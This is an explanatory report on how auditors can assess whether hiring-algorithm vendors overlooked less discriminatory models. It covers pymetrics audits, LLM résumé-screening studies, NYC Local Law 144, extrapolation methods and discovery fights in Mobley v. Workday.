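Lending has better evidence partly because lenders already search. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), researchers including Emily Black and staff at the nonprofit Upturn interviewed 35 people involved in fair lending. They found a baseline of practices for preventing discrimination that is largely missing in other fields, though firms vary widely in how they look for alternatives. Newer search methods also tend to start with loans. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), for example, proposes a broader kind of search and uses mortgages as its case study.

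Hiring datasets are often much smaller. The vendor pymetrics needed only 50 current employees to train a model for a job. If a model recommends 60% of those 50, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points, so two models could look equally good at recognizing good employees even if one were substantially better. Small samples probably also make retrained models differ more from one another. A search would then find plenty of models with smaller gaps between groups, but the vendor would struggle to show that any of them worked as well.

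Measuring the gap in selection rates is easier, because it requires no data on outcomes. A vendor can run each model it is considering on thousands of past applicants who reported their race or sex. The results may not hold for later applicants, which could partly explain why pymetrics models showed adverse impact in use despite the vendor's efforts to prevent it.

Bommasani and colleagues also asked pymetrics to run 495 of its models, built for different jobs and employers, on a random sample of applicants. Each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models. The results show that pymetrics models disagree about people, but they don't show multiplicity, because that would require equally good models for the same job to disagree.

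Language models that read résumés may make some searches much easier, since an employer can change the model or the instructions without training anything. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares the yes-or-no callback decisions of fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, that were given the same instructions and the same applicants. An employer could run the same comparison on its own applicants.

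Small changes to the setup can alter the result. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), researchers showed models pairs of equally qualified candidates. The models chose women more often than men whether or not they were allowed to decline to choose. For software engineering jobs, they chose white candidates more often than Black ones when they could decline, but not when they had to pick someone. The gaps also depended on the model and the job.

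Given this variation, an employer could plausibly find a setup with a smaller gap. But a test that uses equally qualified résumés cannot show whether the new setup would pick people who do the job as well. If nobody has checked whether the current screener predicts job performance, there is no benchmark to compare the alternative against.

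## What can an auditor say without the vendor's development history?

A vendor's development history is its record of the data, prediction targets, candidate models and tests behind a hiring algorithm, and its reasons for choosing the model it released. Outside auditors seldom see it. Without it, they can still describe how the algorithm affects applicants, and with some other kinds of access they can also say a good deal about alternative algorithms.

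The running example shows how much an auditor gains from each kind of access. In it, a hiring algorithm for a sales job advances 480 of 1,200 applicants in group A (40%) and 240 of 800 in group B (30%).

### Outcome counts

An auditor who has only those four counts can say that the algorithm advanced 40% of group A's applicants and 30% of group B's, and that chance would very rarely produce so large a gap. She can't conclude from them that the vendor passed up a fairer model, because an algorithm that made no mistakes could produce the same counts.

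Published audits usually stop at this level. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit every year and advance notice to candidates when an employer uses an automated hiring tool, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* points out that those figures do not show an employer with a failing result, or a candidate who wants to contest a rejection, which decisions or factors produced the gap.

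For the running example, the published results would include the selection rates of 40% and 30% and their ratio, 0.75. A reader would not learn from them what the vendor trained the model to predict, whether anyone had validated the model, or what other models the vendor had tried. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post 0.75 and keep using the tool.

The fines are for breaking the audit and notice rules. They are up to \$500 for a first violation and \$500 to \$1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so 30 days could cost up to \$44,000. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the city's enforcement had been "ineffective" over its first two years. The city had misrouted complaints and reviewed the posted audits superficially. It has agreed to most of the recommended changes. Until those changes take effect, a clean enforcement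 record is weak evidence that an employer complied.

### Queries

An auditor who can submit applications and see the scores can run experiments. The method in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing* takes a list of features that stand in for race, sex or age, resets them to the most favored group's values, and rescores the application with the candidate's qualifications unchanged. If the decision changes, the auditor flags it. Checking all 2,000 applicants in the running example would take 4,000 queries.

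The paper tests the method on two public datasets, one about income and one about reoffending. On the income data, reviewing the 5% of decisions the method ranked as most suspect found 55% of the people harmed by the protected features, while a review guided by group membership found 6%. That result is partly circular, because the paper defines a harmed person by the same rescoring that produces the ranking. The method also misses any stand-in the auditor leaves off the list. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but did not equalize the groups, because the features counted as qualifications were also correlated with group membership.

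Suppose the auditor deletes employment gaps from the applications in the running example and changes nothing else. Another 48 people from group B and 12 from group A now clear the cutoff, and the impact ratio rises to 0.88. She can report that deleting employment gaps moved these 60 rejected applicants above the cutoff, but not that a model without employment gaps would be just as accurate and less discriminatory. She has no evidence about how well the 60 would have sold, and a retrained model might put more weight on other features that correlate with employment gaps. The employer would also have 780 people at the next stage instead of 720.

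Scores also let the auditor recalculate the impact ratio at every cutoff. An employer can usually change the cutoff without the vendor's help, so a different cutoff is one of the few alternatives an outsider can specify completely. To argue that a lower cutoff would serve the employer just as well, she would again need performance data.

Game-based tools, like the one from the vendor pymetrics, are harder to query than some other products because an outsider would have to play the games many times or persuade the vendor to accept made-up results.

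### Job outcomes

Now suppose the auditor gets a file with the score, group and later sales performance of every person in the example. (Such a file would normally come from the vendor's development data, since an employer sees the performance only of people it hires.) If the errors are those of the fixable case described earlier, she can write that the algorithm advanced 83% of the qualified people in group A and 66% of those in group B. She can't conclude from these figures that the vendor could have avoided the difference, because they would be the same whether the vendor ignored a useful feature or never had one.

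The file might help the employer more than the applicant. About 76% of the people who advanced turned out to be qualified, compared with 13% of those who did not. That is strong evidence that the scores predict performance, which the employer has to prove at step two.

An auditor who has outcome data may need few queries to the tool. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether a tool ranks one group less accurately than another. It measures ranking accuracy as the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The method trains stand-in models that agree with every answer the tool has given so far. It finds the stand-in with the largest accuracy gap between groups and the one with the smallest, then queries the tool on the cases where those two disagree most. As the answers come in, the range of possible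 gaps narrows.

In a test on a commercial language model that guessed people's professions from short biographies, the method needed 340 queries on average to get within 0.02 of the true gap, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups needed 1,748. The auditor must already know each person's group and the right answer. The biographies came with professions attached, but an auditor of a hiring algorithm can't look up how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

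### A sample of the training data

An auditor who has some of the vendor's training records, including the features, can train alternative models to tell the fixable case from the limited-features case. If the records include sales experience and the released model ignores it, she can train a model that uses it. If the only feature is processing speed, none of her models will narrow the gap without losing accuracy.

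Suppose the auditor trains a model on part of the sample and tests it on the rest, which has the same mix of people as the applicants. She could justifiably write, "On records kept out of training, a model that also used sales experience advanced 36% of each group and was right about 598 of the 720 people it advanced, compared with 550 for the current model." She could not justifiably write that the vendor refused to use a less discriminatory algorithm, because she does not know whether the vendor had seen such a model or had the sales data when it built its own, or whether the employer ever had a chance to switch.

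### Estimating the trade-off from small models

Training a rival model is manageable when the vendor's model is small. If the vendor uses a large model to process résumés or video interviews, few applicants could afford to train a comparable one. Cen and colleagues propose a method for this situation in which the expert trains only small models.

The method needs four inputs:

- test data, which both sides should already have used to argue about the disparity and about business necessity;
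- a small random sample of the training data;
- the size of the vendor's model, measured by its number of adjustable parameters;
- the number of records the vendor trained it on.

The vendor would have to disclose the last three. Cen and colleagues consider this a modest request, since litigants have asked for much more in past cases. The expert also needs to know how the vendor's model performs on the test data, so she can compare that with the estimate.

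Performance here means cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows when a model is confidently wrong. If someone does well in the job, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, a score of 0.6 adds 0.51 and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. The gap is the difference between the groups' average scores. The expert then proceeds as follows:

1. Train several small models on the sample, each with a different penalty on the gap.
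2. Plot each model's loss against its gap on the test data. The lower edge of the points is the Pareto frontier for models of that size.
3. Repeat with other model sizes and other amounts of data.
4. Fit a formula to the frontiers.
5. Put the vendor's model size and data size into the formula, and see how far the vendor's model lies from the predicted frontier.

The formula has seven constants, $C_1$ to $C_7$:

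$$\text{loss}(\Delta) = C_1 + \frac{C_2}{N^{C_3}} + \frac{C_2}{D^{C_4}} + h(\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training records, and $h$ is a curve whose shape depends on $C_5$, $C_6$ and $C_7$. Because $h$ does not depend on $N$ or $D$, a bigger model or more data moves the whole frontier down without changing its shape, so small models are enough to learn that shape.

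For example, suppose $C_2$ is 2 and both exponents are 0.5. The two middle terms add 0.065 to the loss for a model with 10,000 parameters and 2,000 records, and 0.011 for a vendor's model with a million parameters and 50,000 records. The expert would lower her whole curve by the difference, 0.054, and check whether the vendor's model lies above it.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It treats an applicant's features as unrelated to group membership, and assumes that being in the disadvantaged group lowers everyone's odds of success by the same factor. It also assumes that the best models of a given size fall short of a perfect predictor by the same amount whatever pattern they are learning, and that their average error is the same for both groups. Cen and colleagues think this is reasonable for large models on hard tasks, but expect it to hold only approximately.

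The formula has so far been tested only on 10,000 invented people with 20 features each. The tests deliberately broke the first assumption by making group membership depend on two of the features, and the fitted curves still followed the observed frontiers closely. But the tests varied only the size of the model, not the amount of data, so they do not show whether an expert can extrapolate from a small sample to a vendor's full dataset.

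The claim that seven models could be enough comes from counting the constants in the formula. The seven models would have to differ in size and in the data they used. Otherwise, the first three terms would merge into a single number and the expert could not extrapolate. Cen and colleagues tested 100 penalty weights with three training runs for each, and several different sets of constants still fitted the same points. The method also does not yet provide a margin of error.

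Cen and colleagues argue that the method errs in the vendor's favor, because a limited search will miss some of the best models. But they also suggest choosing a curve just below all the observed points, which makes a better model look easier to achieve. A vendor's expert would surely object to that choice.

The measure of the gap could also mislead in a hiring case. A vendor could bring the groups' average scores together by raising the scores of people in group B who are far below the cutoff. If those people stayed below it, the selection rates would still be 40% and 30%. An expert would have to check the small models' selection rates at the employer's actual cutoff.

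An auditor who uses this method should therefore report its result as an extrapolation and say that nobody has built the predicted model. Cen and colleagues hope the estimate could still support a request for the vendor's model or more of its data, even if a judge does not accept it as proof of an alternative.

### Candidate models, search logs and reasons

The development history is the best evidence of what the vendor knew and when. Suppose the logs for the running example show that the vendor trained 60 models, ranked them by accuracy and released the most accurate, which had a gap of 10 points in testing. Another of the 60 was 0.2 percentage points less accurate and had a gap of 6 points. The auditor can write that the vendor chose among 60 models on accuracy alone and passed over one with nearly the same accuracy and a smaller gap. She would overreach if she wrote that the vendor rejected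 this model because it advanced more people from group B, since the vendor may never have calculated the gaps.

| Record | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate models and training runs | Whether the vendor tried alternatives, and how they compared in its own tests | Whether features or targets it never tried would have done better |
| Selection criteria | Whether the vendor considered disparity at all | Whether its measure of performance was a good one |
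| Dated notes on the choice | The reason the vendor gave at the time | Whether that reason would satisfy a court |

A vendor with no record of a search may have trained only one model and still reached the best result its features allow, as in the limited-features case, so the missing record doesn't show that it overlooked a less discriminatory model. The missing search is still worth reporting because it leaves the vendor with no evidence of its own against an alternative model that an expert puts forward.

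A rejected model that looks better today is also weak evidence of bad faith. The retraining experiments by Laufer and colleagues showed that a developer often cannot tell in advance which version will do best on new people. So the auditor should judge the decision by the figures the vendor had at the time.

A vendor may also have rejected a model out of legal caution. Since June 2026, the Justice Department has taken the position that choosing a model for its smaller racial gap is itself discrimination, and the vendor may have followed a lawyer's advice based on that position. A note showing that the vendor considered a model equally good but rejected it because of the people it would advance would be clearer evidence of bad faith.

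### Two audits of pymetrics

The vendor pymetrics has let outside researchers see more than most companies do. Wilson and colleagues published a company-funded audit of seven of its models in 2021, and Bommasani and colleagues later studied its recommendations for real applicants.

| | Wilson and colleagues (2021) | Bommasani and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the vendor constrain its models against adverse impact in training? | Did the models have adverse impact on actual applicants, job by job? |
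| Evidence | Seven models | Four years of recommendations |
| Vendor's role | Funded the audit | Supplied the data, with no power to edit or veto the research |
| Answer | Yes | Yes, for a minority of positions |

A model can pass a test in development and fail in use, so the two results are compatible. If a model's true selection rates are 40% for group A and 30% for group B, and the vendor tests it on 100 people from each group, the test will show an impact ratio of at least 0.8 about 37% of the time by chance. With 1,000 people from each group, this will happen about 15% of the time. The results may also differ because the applicants differ from the people in the vendor's test data.

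Neither audit shows whether pymetrics could have built a better model. The 2021 result is good evidence that the company tried to limit disparities, but a model constrained to stay above a threshold may not have the smallest gap available. Bommasani and colleagues had data on millions of outcomes but could not see the models that pymetrics considered and discarded.

### Discovery and the Workday case

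An applicant who sues can use discovery to demand documents that an auditor can only ask for. Cen and colleagues describe how discovery could fail, in a scenario where a plaintiff asks for the training data and then for the model, the vendor says that both are trade secrets, and the judge agrees. However, a federal judge can order a company to reveal a trade secret on restricted terms, for example only to the other side's experts. In the leading case on hiring software, the vendor won with arguments other than trade secrecy.

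That case, *Mobley v. Workday*, involves three features of the company's software. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight rates how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Mobley first asked the vendor, Workday, for the group membership of people in the data it had used to check its models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists," and the Northern District of California accepted this. The court did not consider his requests for documents on how Workday developed its tools, because the two sides disagreed about whether they had discussed those requests beforehand. The court also asked for further briefs on the bias tests, but the plaintiffs never filed them, according to a later order available from Justia.

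The plaintiffs tried again in 2026. On May 29, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, covered Workday's bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lists her reasons: Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the company ran the tests to get legal advice, and it had not given the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday advertised its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet," but the judge held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not give up the privilege.

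Workday claimed protection for its testing data, code and results. The judge agreed that the tests were relevant but upheld the protection, reasoning that the choice of data could reveal what the lawyers were thinking. Favro, in *AI Governance*, calls this "a striking development" because privilege does not normally protect underlying facts. Favro advises companies that want the same protection to put lawyers in charge of the testing and limit who can see it.

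If vendors follow that advice, auditors may encounter more companies that have searched for alternatives but can't be forced to disclose the search. An auditor should therefore not treat a refusal to share tests as evidence that no tests exist or that the results were bad. But a vendor that wants to prove in court that it looked hard for a better model will probably have to reveal its search.

The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday's contracts gave it no right to obtain the data on demand. Some customers had already told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns employers that they may have to produce the data themselves under subpoena, and suggests negotiating for access to their own scoring data and bias-test results before signing with a vendor. An auditor will usually do better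 to ask the employer for scores and outcomes, and the vendor for everything about development.

The plaintiffs did win one category of documents. Because Workday uses its own hiring tools, the judge ordered it to produce its EEO-1 reports (annual counts of a company's workforce by race, sex and job category) and its records from federal contractor reviews. These documents may help show what Workday knew about disparities. But EEO-1 reports leave out rejected applicants, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from them.

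The suit already covered race, disability and age. It now also includes sex discrimination and claims under California law, and in September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed that request on November 10. It also asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined an age discrimination claim, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. Judge Rita Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

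Workday's filings show how missing records can weaken a case. The company argues that there is no evidence that its software scored most of the 15,000. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data from discovery do not contain it, and gave no opinion on causation. It also says applicants described the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The court has not ruled on these arguments. The comparison of employers is weak evidence because most applications to any employer fail, and personal statements cannot reveal a difference in selection rates.

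### State rules on records and disclosure

Some state laws help ensure that records exist before anyone sues. California's employment regulations require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, along with applications and personnel files. An auditor there should be able to reconstruct the counts and scores long after the hiring decisions. The rule is less useful for finding a vendor's discarded models because it mainly covers employers' records.

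An employer that keeps no records also takes a risk. CDF Labor Law notes that a plaintiff or agency may be able to infer adverse impact from the missing data. Inferring a disparity this way does not help prove that a less discriminatory algorithm was available.

Connecticut has gone further on disclosure. From October 2027, employers there must disclose a tool's purpose, its trade name, the kinds of data it uses and how it assesses people. An auditor would then know which features to ask about, but not what alternatives the vendor considered. Since October 1, 2026, employers also cannot defend against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool, according to Mills. The state's civil rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, which gives companies a reason to keep and show it.

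Consumer-reporting law may be another way to obtain scores, because it gives people rights to see certain files that companies compile about them. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, alleges that the vendor creates applicant profiles and scores without adequate disclosure. If the claim succeeds, applicants may be able to see their own scores. An auditor could then pool scores from many applicants who volunteer them, but volunteers may differ from other applicants.

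### Wording the finding

A careful auditor reports what she asked for, who refused and on what grounds, as well as what she measured. For the running example, with scores from the employer but nothing from the vendor, her finding might read:

> From January to June 2026, the hiring algorithm advanced 480 of 1,200 applicants in group A (40%) and 240 of 800 in group B (30%). Group B's impact ratio was 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.85. If the groups' true selection rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about five times in a million. The result meets the usual statistical test for adverse impact at the screening stage. The auditor had no data on job performance, so she has reached no conclusion on whether the scores predict performance, whether the employer complied with Title VII, or whether an equally effective algorithm with a smaller gap was available.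 On August 3, she asked the employer for applicants' scores, the cutoff and the performance records of the people it hired. She asked the vendor for its validation study, the model's features, prediction target and size, the number of training records and a random sample of them. She also asked the vendor for the candidate models, their accuracy and selection rates in testing, and the dated reasons for choosing the released model. The employer supplied the scores and the cutoff but not the performance records. The vendor declined all her requests, citing attorney-client privilege for its bias tests and trade secrecy for the rest. The auditor infers nothing from the vendor's refusal about what its records contain.
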